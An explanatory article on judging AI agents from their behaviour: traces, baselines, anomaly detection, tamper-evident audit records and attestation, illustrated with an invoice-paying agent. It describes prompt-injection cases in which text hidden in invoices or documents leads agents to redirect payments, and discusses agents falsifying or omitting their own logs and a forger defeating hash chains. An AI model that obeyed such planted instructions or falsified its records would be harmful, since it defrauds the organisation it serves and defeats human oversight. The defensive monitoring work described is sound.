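# Behavioural Trust Signals for AI Agents: Baselines, Anomaly Detection and the Inference of Intent from Actions

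## What a behavioural trust signal is

A behavioural trust signal is an observation of what an AI agent did that should change how much someone relies on it. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks for a user or an organisation. The language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. The tools let it act on other systems, for instance to search a mailbox, change a database entry or release a payment. Organisations give agents accounts and access rights, much as they do staff. Valid credentials determine who may enter a system, but an agent that holds them can still pay the wrong supplier, so people who rely on agents also look at what they do.

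The word "should" in this definition excludes observations that reliable and unreliable agents are equally likely to produce. Such observations give no reason to rely on an agent more or less, however striking they look. A signal can raise reliance, as with a long series of correctly paid invoices, or lower it, as with an unexplained change of bank account.

### The record of a run

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and permissions. When the model requests a tool, the harness makes the call and returns the result. An action is one observable step by the agent, usually a tool call with its arguments and result. A run is one execution of one task, from the request to the last action, and a trace is the ordered record of the events in a run. Usage varies. For example, the AI company Anthropic calls a run a "trial" in its guidance on testing agents,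 and treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms.

Anthropic also distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may end a run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The agent's account of its work therefore needs checking. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) checked such claims for five agent configurations on 108 benchmark tasks. They asked whether the benchmark's grading logic supported the result, whether the agent had earned a pass through traceable computation, whether its completion claim matched what had happened, and whether the result held when the agent repeated the task. Of 84 recorded passes, 19 (22.6%) cleared all four checks. Depending on the configuration, scores on 18 to 46% of tasks did not stay within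 one band over five runs. These percentages may not carry over to office work, but they are a good reason to give little weight to "task completed" or to a single good run.

### An invoice and a changed bank account

A company might use an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. In an ordinary run, the agent reads an invoice, looks up the supplier in the company's records, matches the invoice to the purchase order and pays. One day, it reads an invoice and looks up the supplier as usual, but then edits the supplier's bank details and pays without matching the invoice to the purchase order.

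The supplier may have changed banks and put the new account on the invoice, or the invoice may contain a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material the agent reads, which it follows as if its user had given them. The attack is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the document it works on as the same kind of text, with no firm boundary between them. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III* sorts the hiding places into web pages, images and documents. SecurityWeek describes a case from the security firm Bowbridge in which an agent had to find the cheapest of several supplier quotes, and one quote had an instruction hidden in its metadata, the descriptive data that readers do not normally see.

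Models vary in how readily they follow such text. In *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, Turrin describes an informal test with a real business report whose hidden instructions promoted one platform. He gave four chatbots the file and asked each to name the leading source in the field. Two named the promoted platform, one named another, and the fourth named the promoted platform but warned him that the file contained instructions to do so. He counts two of the four as taken in, but someone who had recorded only which platform each chatbot named would have counted three. The verdict can therefore depend on what the observer records, though one question per chatbot is too few to estimate rates reliably.

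*Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, by the payment-security vendor Eftsure, describes a hypothetical version of almost the same accounts-payable scenario, in which text in an invoice's notes field leads the agent to update the supplier's bank account and prioritise the payment. Security researchers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a highly privileged system that acts for an attacker with few privileges. People fall for the same fraud. According to ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026), an Australian construction firm paid a AU$900,000 invoice in 2024 that came from a supplier's genuine email address, after criminals had got into the supplier's system and changed the account details. The firm's bank recovered most of the money. A convincing invoice from the right address is therefore weak evidence that a change of bank account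 is genuine, whether a person or an agent processes it.

### Trust and the things that resemble it

Trust is an attitude of the relying party, the person or system that depends on the agent, while trustworthiness is a property of the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes this distinction for people. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues make it for machines in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which calls trust a choice one makes about another system and trustworthiness a quality of that system. Trust also has a scope. Philosophers usually treat it as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X. For example, a finance department that trusts its agent to pay invoices has no reason yet to let it negotiate contracts.

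Suppose the accounts-payable agent has made a thousand correct payments and the department has stopped checking them. The vendor then replaces the underlying model with one that follows hidden instructions more readily. The agent is now less trustworthy, but the department trusts it as much as before, based on evidence that was good for the old model.

The opposite mismatch appears in *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), which measured trust among cooperating agents as a fall in costly checking. The more capable models cut their checks on a teammate with a proven record by roughly 60 to 85%, compared with the same model without memory. Smaller models cut their checks little or not at all, even when a teammate had a good record. Agents that kept verifying everything hesitated longer, and their failures were more likely to come from indecision than from misplaced trust.

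People's opinion of an agent's reliability does not by itself settle whether they should rely on it in a given situation. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, separates reliability trust, the subjective probability that another party will do what one depends on it to do, from decision trust, the willingness to depend on it in a given situation. In his example, people refuse to climb down an old, worn rope from a third-floor window during a fire drill but use it in a real fire, though their opinion of the rope is the same both times. An agent's trust level is an estimate of reliability trust, meaning how far people can currently rely on the agent for a stated kind of task. At the same trust level, a company can sensibly let the agent pay an invoice for €40 unattended but not one for €400,000.

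Some philosophers would not call any of this trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Annette Baier holds that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed, and that someone who closely monitors another person relies on that person without trusting them. On this view, a firm that reads every trace relies on its agent but does not trust it. The economist Oliver Williamson, whom Jøsang discusses, wanted to drop the word from models of economic interaction because he considered reliability, utility and risk sufficient. Jøsang answers that those notions leave open how to collect, process and pass on the evidence, which is the practical problem. The engineering usage fits what philosophers call risk-assessment views, on which to trust someone is to see a low risk in relying on them. The usage varies, though, and *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) applies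 "trust state" to a partly finished trace.

Reputation is what others report about the agent. Jøsang points out that "I trust you despite your bad reputation" is a normal thing to say, because personal experience typically carries more weight than reports. A company might hear from other firms that an agent product pays invoices twice, but keep using it because the company's own two years of traces contain no double payment.

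Permission is what the organisation allows. In the running example, the edit E is within the agent's permissions because the company has given the agent the right to update supplier records. The edit passes the permission check whether it is honest or fraudulent. Hunt, chief product officer of the security vendor Securonix, says that a security team can learn from access controls whether an identity may perform an action, but rather less about whether the action makes sense in context. An agent can also exceed its permissions without giving much cause for worry, for example when it tries to open a forbidden folder because a user pasted the wrong link.

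Attestation is signed proof of what software or hardware is running, not of what it has done. In the scheme that Birkholz and colleagues describe, a device (the attester) produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and the relying party uses the result to decide, for example, whether to send the device health records. For the accounts-payable agent, attestation could prove that the approved harness is running, unmodified, on approved hardware. It would give the same result on the day of the changed bank account, because a prompt injection arrives in the invoice and need not alter the software.

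### From audit records to agent analytics

Judging an account by its behaviour is older than the web. Pearson's *A Historical Perspective* begins its timeline in 1980, when James P. Anderson wrote in a technical report for a classified customer that audit records could help identify computer misuse. In 1985 the US Navy funded the research institute SRI to build a prototype detection system that combined statistics with fixed rules.

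Denning (1987) generalised the idea, hypothesising that abnormal patterns of use in a system's audit records reveal security violations. Her model contains profiles that describe, with metrics and statistics, how a subject such as a user behaves towards an object such as a file. It also has rules for learning about behaviour from the audit records and detecting anomalies. The model does not depend on a particular computer system or type of intrusion, which helps to explain why people still build on it.

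Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, applied behavioural baselines to programs. They recorded short sequences of system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, and presented evidence that these sequences distinguish well between normal and abnormal operation of several common UNIX programs. They collected normal behaviour both by putting a program through as many of its normal uses as possible and by tracing it in live use. Baselines for programs and for people are both relevant to AI agents, which are programs that do work resembling a clerk's.

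Companies came to know the approach mainly as user behaviour analytics, a marketing technique that security teams applied to employees' accounts. The software learns each account's usual pattern and raises an alert when, for example, someone signs in with the right password at an unusual time. In 2015 the research firm Gartner coined the wider term "user and entity behaviour analytics", which also covers devices, applications and servers. Vendors now extend the same products to agents, which Hunt calls agent and entity behaviour analytics. DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike Agentic SOC brings rogue AI under control* reports the security company CrowdStrike's claim that its product learns the normal behaviour of an agent and of its owner, then flags unusual activity that breaks no policy. Neither Hunt nor DQ Channels gives a detection rate.

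Agents lack several regularities that these products exploit in people. An agent can act at any hour and in volumes no person could match, so a burst of activity at three in the morning may just be a scheduled job. Hunt adds that agents explore the limits of their access rights much faster than any person could, which leaves less time between the first odd action and the damage.

Operators also copy agents. A hundred copies may share one model, one harness and one set of credentials, and an invoice that misleads one of them will probably mislead others. A security team may not know which copy acted. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* cites a software company's security chief, who says that when AI activity lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine, the team may see the network traffic but struggle to tell which agent generated it. An agent that exists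 for a single job also has no history of its own to compare its actions with.

An agent's behaviour can also change abruptly. A model update or an edit to the agent's skills (files of instructions for particular kinds of work) can alter it between two runs while the agent's name and account stay the same. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) scores individual skill updates for shifts in a behavioural trait. The method has so far been validated for one trait, the tendency to seek data, on 63 public skills from one repository.

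Security professionals disagree about how well their organisations baseline agent behaviour. Abnormal AI surveyed 525 of them at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior* reports that 87% of security teams claimed behavioural baselining was mostly or fully in operation. But Help Net Security reports from the same survey that nearly half called their organisations not at all effective at baselines for agents, while about two in five chose "very" or "extremely" effective. About 72% thought themselves better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human accounts than from people. Non-human accounts include service accounts that run a scheduled backup, and these are much easier to predict than an agent that chooses its own steps. All of these figures are self-assessments, and Abnormal AI sells behavioural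 security products.

### From the record to a decision

The path from a trace to an act of reliance has six links. The table follows them through the changed bank account.

| Link | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The trace of the run | R, L, E, P, with arguments and results |
| Baseline | A model of normal behaviour, as a comparison for new behaviour | Invoices normally produce R, L, M, P |
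| Deviation | The distance from the baseline, often as a number (a deviation score) | E is new and M is missing |
| Inferred goal | The goal that best explains the actions | To register a genuine change of bank, or to carry out an instruction planted in the invoice |
| Trust level | The current estimate of how far people can rely on the agent for this kind of task | Lower for payments to new accounts, perhaps unchanged for others |
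| Decision | What the relying party does | Hold the payment and call the supplier on a number already on file |

Only the record is observation; the later links add assumptions. The trace shows that E came before P, but whether E is unusual depends on which past runs went into the baseline. Automatic labels can blur the difference between observation and assumption. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) audited behavioural detectors on synthetic arithmetic and chemistry tasks and found outputs that were correct under the detector's rule but incomplete or misleading as descriptions of the trace. A detector that labelled every payment after a bank edit "payment diversion" would have this fault. It would apply its rule correctly to R, L, E, P, but its label would assume the answer to the question that an investigator has to settle.

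An anomaly is behaviour that is improbable under the baseline, whether or not it is harmful. Hunt lists misuse, compromise, configuration drift and a legitimate change in how people use the agent as possible causes. To identify the cause, an investigator needs to know the assigned task, which is what the user or operator asked the agent to do and the limits they set. If that day's request was to process invoices and register any bank changes that suppliers had confirmed, E may be what the company wanted, although the missing purchase-order match still needs an explanation.

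In this field, intent can mean the goal that best explains a sequence of actions, with no claim about inner experience. Without a definition like this, it is easy to describe agents inconsistently. Hunt writes in a single sentence that agents have no intent and that they are motivated to succeed.

Companies leave much of this reading to a monitor, a program or model that reads traces and raises alerts. Its recall is the share of harmful runs that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. The base rate is the share of all runs that are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are harmful, and it affects analysts most directly because they have to investigate the false alarms. Just over half of the respondents to the Abnormal AI survey said that their organisations typically needed at least four hours to detect, investigate and repair an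 anomaly, and a false alarm about a supplier's legitimate change of bank can take up much of that time.

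## Recording what an agent did

Investigators can reason only from what the harness or another program recorded, and products differ a good deal in what they keep. An investigator can infer something from a trace only if it records who acted, for whom, on what request, with which tool and arguments, with what result, when, and under which model and harness version.

In the run with the changed bank account, the agent reads an invoice (R), looks up the supplier (L), edits the supplier's bank details (E) and pays (P). Suppose the invoice is for €12,400 and the edit replaces an account ending in 2210 with one ending in 8843. Each field missing from the record leaves a different question unanswered.

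| Field | In this run | Question that stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Copy 17 of the accounts-payable agent | Which copy should the company stop? |
| For whom | The clerk who started the run | Did this person have authority over bank details? |
| Request | "Process today's invoices" | Did the assigned task include registering bank changes? |
| Tool and arguments | Supplier record edited, 2210 replaced by 8843 | Where did the money go? |
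| Result | Edit accepted, payment released | Did the company lose anything, or did the bank refuse the payment? |
| Time | Edit at 10:02:11, payment at 10:02:14 | Did the new account receive this payment or only later ones? |
| Model and harness version | The versions in use that morning | Are last month's runs still a fair comparison? |

Tool names without arguments are a poor substitute for the full record, because the agent would leave the same sequence, R, L, E, P, if it had corrected a typing error in the account number. The result of R matters as much as the arguments of E, because a prompt injection would be in the invoice text that R returned. If the harness stored only a file name and someone has since replaced the file, nobody can check the original for a hidden instruction. If the model version is missing, the team has to guess the model from its behaviour.

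### Existing record formats

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software records its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a timed step with an identifier and a pointer to the step that caused it. The conventions for generative AI include spans for calling a model, running a tool and invoking an agent, with standard names for fields such as the model and the tool. Recording prompts, tool arguments and tool results is opt-in because they can contain private data. A company that keeps the defaults would learn that the agent called the record-editing tool at 10:02:11, but not which account number it entered.

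Security teams need to put events from many products into one form. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a shared vocabulary for such events, and its AI profile adds fields for events that involve a model. Microsoft has its own schema for agent events. These schemas help an analyst line up the bank edit with the logins and network traffic around it, but the clerk's original request may still be in another system.

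A third kind of record is meant to preserve the whole run. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for it. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and that is not a standard. The first version dates from February 2026 and expired on 29 August, and the second is dated 31 August 2026. The draft is intended for the standards track but remains an individual draft. In slides for an IETF meeting in Shenzhen, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2025) were still looking for a working group to adopt it.

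A record in this format gives the model and its provider, then lists the session's entries in order. An entry is a message, a tool call, a tool result, a piece of reasoning or a system event. For E, the tool-call entry would hold the tool's name and its input, including the new account number, and a shared identifier could link it to the entry with the result. Several of the fields in the table above are optional, so a record can conform to the format without the harness version or the time of any action. The format also has no dedicated field for the identity of the person the agent works for, although a producer may add one. *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, a set of slides from a later IETF meeting, proposes carrying the record inside a vCon, a format for conversations between people that already has fields for parties and consent.

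Many of the optional fields reflect what existing products log. In a February 2026 working copy of *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, Birkholz and Heldt (2026) report that they based the format on 1,452 sessions from five coding agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor. They checked 13 combinations of agent and model against it. Their notes state how many products supply each field.

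| Field | Products that supply it, out of five |
|---|---|
| Tool name and arguments | 5 |
| Tool result | 4 |
| Time of the entry | 4 |
| Model | 4 |
| Identifier linking a call to its result | 3 |
| Success or error status | 3 |
| Harness version | 2 |
| Link to the parent message | 2 |

Cursor's logs had no times, identifiers or model name. The converter generated a session identifier and entered "unknown" for the model, so a field in a converted record may come from the converter rather than the product. This is partly why the format has a field for the recording tool. All five products write software, and the sessions came from a single benchmark, so the test shows little about how well the format would suit other kinds of agents, such as one that pays invoices.

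Birkholz and colleagues warn that complete traces may also expose passwords in tool calls and personal data from databases in tool results. They recommend keeping records for at least 12 months, which matches the payment card industry's rule, while the EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. Privacy law, however, favours earlier deletion. One compromise is to delete the content and keep a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which can be used to check that a surviving copy is unaltered but not to build a baseline.

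### Linking three events

The fingerprint is a hash, a short value that a program computes from data and that almost certainly changes when the data changes. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it. Suppose, as a toy example, that the contents of L, E and P are the numbers 12, 35 and 41. Each hash is the remainder when 10 times the previous hash, plus the content, is divided by 97. The first record uses 0 as the previous hash.

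| Event | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| E | 35 | 12 | 155 − 97 = 58 |
| P | 41 | 58 | 621 − 582 = 39 |

Suppose someone later changes the account number in E, so that its content becomes 36. E's hash should now be 59, but the stored hash is still 58. If the forger changes that to 59 as well, P's hash should be 49, but the stored hash is 39. Deleting E is also detectable, because P refers to a previous hash of 58, while the record now before it has a hash of 12.

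A forger who recomputes the whole chain gets 12, 59 and 49, which is consistent. To guard against this, the recorder digitally signs the original last hash, 39, with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The forger cannot produce a valid signature for 49 without the private key. The toy function has only 97 possible values, so it is easy to find two inputs with the same hash. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

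Two kinds of tampering leave the chain valid. If someone removes P, the last event, L and E still form a valid chain that ends in 58. To notice the loss, an auditor needs a signed closing record with the number of events, or a copy of the final hash from elsewhere. The owner of the key can also keep two chains. A version without E has the hashes 12 and 64, and the owner can sign it as easily as the true one. An auditor who receives this version will find nothing wrong unless someone else holds the longer one.

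Birkholz and colleagues require a recorder that builds its record during a session to sign it at the end or at set checkpoints. A signature cannot reveal changes made before signing, so if the recorder signs once an hour, anyone with write access to the log has up to an hour to alter new entries before they are signed. The times in the record are also the signer's claims. A signer can later disown a record by claiming that the key was stolen, unless an independent service registered the signature soon after it was made.

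### True and complete records

Birkholz and colleagues correctly write in the draft that a valid signature establishes who produced the record but does not guarantee that its contents are true. The claim in the slides for the Shenzhen meeting, "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior", is too strong.

In the payment run, the harness might record "payment released" because the bank's system acknowledged the request, even though the bank rejected the payment a minute later. The entry would then be wrong despite its valid signature. Reasoning entries need similar caution, since the draft itself lists as a problem that an agent's visible reasoning can differ from the reasoning behind its actions. Some model providers encrypt the reasoning, so an auditor can't read it without the provider's help.

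Completeness is harder to establish than integrity. An agent that controls its own recording can leave entries out or falsify them, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. Placing the recorder in the harness, outside the agent's reach, helps, but it then captures only the calls that pass through the harness. If the agent can run scripts, a single recorded call may start a script that sends ten requests to the bank.

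The practical way to find missing entries in a trace is to compare it with a record that someone else keeps. If the bank's statement lists 41 payments from the agent's account and the traces contain 40, one is missing from the traces, even if every signature is valid. This works for payments because the bank keeps its own records, but there may be no second record of which files the agent read.

### Evidence of state and evidence of behaviour

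Kamimura's individual Internet-Draft on behavioural evidence and remote attestation distinguishes attestation, which provides evidence about whether a system is in a trustworthy state, from evidence of what the system did. Neither can replace the other. Attestation alone would have missed the changed bank account, and a flawless list of payments is of little use if an intruder has replaced the program that wrote it.

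*Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes binding records of an agent's actions to attestation evidence for the machine. It is an individual Internet-Draft, intended as informational. The sixth revision is dated 31 August 2026 and expires on 4 March 2027. In it, Sokolov asks whether existing mechanisms already cover the idea. The draft centres on the "action evidence package", a signed record of one action. The proposed claims contain an identifier for the action and hashes of the authority for it, the action itself, its outcome and the attestation evidence. A hash of the previous record is optional.

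In Sokolov's example, which is close to the accounts-payable case, a person approves a mandate that lets an agent pay one named supplier up to a fixed amount before a deadline. When the agent submits the payment, the recorder creates the package at the point where the instruction can take effect. A verifier then checks the state of the machine. The relying party separately checks that the supplier and amount fall within the mandate, that the hashes match the records it has seen, and that the action identifier is new.

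Separating the two checks is useful because the machine can pass while the payment fails, for instance when someone pairs the payment with another mandate. Whether the payment check catches the changed bank account depends on the wording of the mandate. If the mandate names only the supplier and a limit of €15,000, a payment of €12,400 to the account ending in 8843 passes both checks. The payment fails if the mandate also names the account ending in 2210.

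The binding must run in both directions. If the package only refers to the machine's evidence, a forger can attach a false outcome to valid evidence, so the data that the machine signs must also include the hash of the outcome. Sokolov tested this part with a software imitation of a TPM, a chip that stores measurements of a machine's software and signs them on request, and with Veraison, an open-source verifier. Veraison accepted evidence with the expected outcome hash and rejected evidence with a different outcome or a single altered byte.

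The same experiment showed that Veraison's reference scheme could have accepted an old answer as new. A verifier normally prevents this by sending a fresh random number with each request, but the scheme did not compare that number with the one in the signed evidence. Sokolov acknowledges that the test included no hardware chip, no check of authority and no complete package. Even a full version would prove only that a particular outcome hash was part of the signed state, not that the payment arrived.

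Hashes also hide less than they appear to. Sokolov notes that anyone who can guess a supplier and an amount can test the guess against a published hash. Suppose a company has 400 suppliers and pays amounts of up to €20,000, and the hashed instruction contains only the supplier and the amount. With amounts counted in cents, there are 800 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, but then every auditor needs access to that value.

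### Short-lived agents and sub-agents

To use any of these records, someone must be able to tell which agent acted. Suppose the accounts-payable agent receives 60 invoices and starts a sub-agent, acting on its instructions, for each one. Every sub-agent runs for thirty seconds on a temporary virtual machine and uses the company's single service account at the bank. Twenty of them are running at 10:02:14, when the €12,400 leaves.

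The bank's log records the service account and the time. If the sub-agents' traces have reached a central store, the amount and invoice number identify the right sub-agent. If the machine disappeared before sending its trace, investigators cannot tell which of the twenty candidates was responsible. Signing the record at the end of the session does not help if an agent crashes in its twenty-eighth second. Checkpoints every five seconds would save most of its record if each is sent off the machine immediately.

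A complete trace can still point to the wrong culprit. Suppose the parent agent read the hidden instruction in an email and told the sub-agent to register the new account and pay, and the sub-agent did so. In the format that Birkholz and colleagues propose, the message type "user" covers input from both people and upstream agents, so an investigator with only the sub-agent's record could conclude that an employee had ordered the change.

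Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) address this problem in *Agent Auditing Architecture*, an individual Internet-Draft dated 18 May 2026 that expires on 19 November. They argue that auditors must be able to link a user's intent to the resulting actions across protocols and organisations. They also want authorisation recorded as something that changes during a run, because agents delegate work and people intervene. For example, at 10:02:10, one second before the edit, a manager might withdraw the agents' right to edit bank details. Whether the sub-agent still had permission would depend on how quickly the withdrawal reached it and whether two machines' clocks agreed to within a second.

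Sokolov's package has an optional field that links an action to such delegation records. The field holds a reference that each agent would have to pass on to the agents it starts. A sub-agent from another company may use a different format or drop the reference. The records on either side of it may then be intact and correctly signed, but with nothing to connect them.

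## Baselines of normal behaviour

Even with a complete trace of the run with the changed bank account, an investigator needs a baseline to tell whether the edit was unusual. A baseline is an estimate of how probable each behaviour is under stated conditions, based on a chosen set of runs. Whoever builds one has to decide which runs to include, over what period, what to measure and which conditions to hold fixed.

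Whether an action looks rare can depend on the conditions under which its rate is measured. Suppose the accounts-payable agent processed 1,000 invoices last quarter and edited a supplier's bank details in 12 of those runs. The overall rate of edits is 1.2%, but if only 20 of the invoices included notice of a new account, and all 12 edits fell among them, the rate for such invoices is 60%.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), which looks at how outsiders might detect an AI system that has escaped control, also defines a baseline as the behaviour expected under given conditions. One expert interviewed for it called anomaly detection the best available way to find threats nobody has seen before. The interviews also included a warning that the method has a mixed record in cybersecurity, where hand-written descriptions of known attacks have historically worked better.

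A baseline is useful only if agents have habits, and there is some evidence that they do. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) changed which group of tools worked reliably without telling the agents, and found that they settled into a small number of recurring routines, though not all into the same ones.

### History, peers and tasks

The most obvious comparison is with the agent's own history. Microsoft sells a product that learns each agent's normal activity and flags changes such as access to unfamiliar resources or a sudden rise in sign-ins. It would probably catch the accounts-payable agent opening the payroll database for the first time. But an agent's history is a poor guide if something was wrong from the start. If a faulty setup has made the agent copy every invoice to an outside address since its first day, the copying is part of its normal behaviour.

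A peer group consists of agents with the same role or deployment. If 99 copies of the accounts-payable agent edit bank details in about 1% of their runs and copy 17 does so in 9%, the company has reason to examine copy 17, even if that copy has always behaved this way. The comparison fails when the same hidden instruction reaches every copy, because they all change together.

Agents with the same role and similar success rates can work quite differently. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 traces of coding agents. They found 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness but different models, and whose success rates on at least 50 shared tasks were within one percentage point of each other. They compared each pair on six measures of working style, such as the number of actions and of test runs. All 60 pairs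 differed reliably on at least two measures, and 58 differed on at least three. To check how much of this could be chance, they split each agent's runs randomly into two halves and compared the halves. Three or more measures differed in only 0.78% of those comparisons. A company that pools its invoice agents into one baseline should therefore check that they run on the same model.

People are even less suitable as peers. An executive of the security vendor Exabeam argues in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* that an agent may legitimately contact dozens of services within seconds. Even with well-chosen peers, a difference is only a reason to look closer. *ProvAgent* (2026), a system for investigating intrusions, uses a language model to compare suspicious parts of a computer system with harmless peers, and its instructions to the model include the rule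 that a difference alone is not an anomaly.

A task-level baseline pools runs that share a purpose, regardless of which agent carried them out. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) builds such baselines for a healthcare scenario and a corporate procurement scenario. Its system learns from normal traces the order in which tools are called, which tools can swap places, and how the calls should relate to each other. For instance, a patient with foot pain should not be sent to the ear, nose and throat department. On the paper's own procurement test set, the system scored 0.96 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall.

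A new trace can add to the orders of tool calls that this system permits, but it cannot remove any. If someone mistakes a fraudulent run for a normal one, its order of calls stays permitted until someone rebuilds the baseline. Task baselines also depend on sorting the runs correctly. Suppose a clerk asks the agent to "sort out the complaint from supplier 212", and the harness files the run under correspondence. The complaint turns out to be about payments to a closed account, so the agent corrects the bank details. The correction looks extreme for correspondence, although it would be routine for supplier maintenance.

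### Declared behaviour and AgentTrust

The operator's description of the agent can also serve as a baseline. In Agent2Agent, an open protocol for communication between agents, this description is the agent card, which lists the agent's skills so that other agents can find it and delegate work to it. The card does not restrict the agent to those skills.

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, an open-source tool that compares an agent's declared behaviour with its observed behaviour. The paper's example is a weather agent whose card declares one skill, looking up current conditions for cities. AgentTrust uses the card to generate three sets of test requests. The first contains requests within the declared skill, such as a question about the weather in Paris. The second contains requests clearly outside it, such as one to schedule a meeting. The third contains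 near misses, which use weather vocabulary but ask for something outside the skill, such as how much snow Boston had last winter.

A language model grades each reply from 0 to 1 for compliance. When traces are available, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent called. The tools the agent uses on requests within its declared skill become the observed baseline, and the grading model then judges whether each tool fits a declared skill.

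Red Hat describes three patterns of violation:

- In scope leakage, the agent takes on a request that it should refuse, for instance by calling the weather tool when someone asks about hiking trails near Denver.
- In behavioural-textual divergence, it politely refuses, but the trace contains a call to an undeclared tool before the refusal.
- In parametric override, it answers a question about today's weather in Tokyo from what the model learned in training, without calling the weather tool at all.

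If the agent uses a declared tool on a request outside its scope, AgentTrust halves the score for that test, but a single call to an undeclared tool reduces the agent's entire trust score to zero. Tool calls that fail for technical reasons do not count.

The comparison can catch an agent exceeding its job on its first day, but it depends on the card's wording and the choice of tests. If the accounts-payable agent's card reads "pays supplier invoices", ordinary test invoices will never lead to a bank edit, so the editing tool will be missing from the observed baseline even though the company granted it on purpose. Red Hat acknowledges this difficulty for agents with many tools. If the card reads "manages supplier payments", the grading model has to classify a bank edit as inside or outside the job, and Red Hat warns that this model may share weaknesses with the agent it grades. AgentTrust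 currently covers only single exchanges. Red Hat reports that violations cluster around the near misses but publishes no counts.

### What to measure

| Measure | For the accounts-payable agent | Common comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tool frequencies | Share of calls that are bank edits | Divergence between two distributions |
| Order of calls | Whether matching comes before payment | Edit distance |
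| Volume | Payments per hour | Distance from the mean, in standard deviations |
| Resources touched | Supplier records and folders opened | Overlap between two sets |
| Cost per task | Model charges for one invoice | Standard deviation divided by the mean |

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it by the length of the longer sequence. An ordinary invoice run is R, L, M, P, where M is the purchase-order match. The suspicious run R, L, E, P has a bank edit, E, in place of M. That is one replacement in four steps, or 0.25. A run that looks up the supplier before reading the invoice, L, R, M, P, differs from the ordinary run by two replacements, or 0.5. The harmless change of order therefore scores twice as high as the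 suspicious bank edit.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) measures overlap with the Jaccard similarity of the action types in two runs, which is the number of types found in both runs divided by the number found in either. The ordinary and suspicious runs share three of five action types, so their similarity is 0.6. The same calculation works for folders or supplier records. For cost, suppose half of all invoices cost 8 cents to process and half cost 12 cents. The mean is 10 cents and the standard deviation is 2 cents, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.2.

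Some of these measures vary less between runs than others. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks, a simulated customer-service desk and a set of general assistant tasks, and ran every task five times. The agents were much more consistent in which kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Cost and computing use varied a lot, especially on the assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to solve a task. A baseline of tool frequencies is therefore likely to be less noisy than one based on order, but it cannot detect when an agent takes the usual actions in the wrong order, such as paying before checking.

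### Comparing two periods

Suppose the company compares 100 runs from March with 100 from April, each with four calls. In March, 96 runs followed the ordinary sequence and four contained a bank edit instead of the purchase-order match. In April, the numbers were 80 and 20.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions of tool calls are. If *p* is a tool's share of calls in March, *q* its share in April and *m* the average of the two, the tool contributes ½ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*). The divergence is the sum of these contributions over all tools. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no tool in common.

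| Tool | March (*p*) | April (*q*) | Average (*m*) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice (R) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Look up supplier (L) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Match purchase order (M) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.0013 |
| Edit bank details (E) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.0105 |
| Pay (P) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0118 |

Bank edits have become five times as common, but the divergence is only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 because most of the agent's work has not changed. If the underlying rate had stayed the same and the runs were independent, a gap as wide as 4 against 20 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. Checking the contributions helps, since nearly nine-tenths of the divergence comes from E.

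The older Kullback–Leibler divergence, from which this one derives, becomes infinite if an agent uses a tool in April that it did not use in March, as happens with its first bank edit. Averaging the two periods avoids this.

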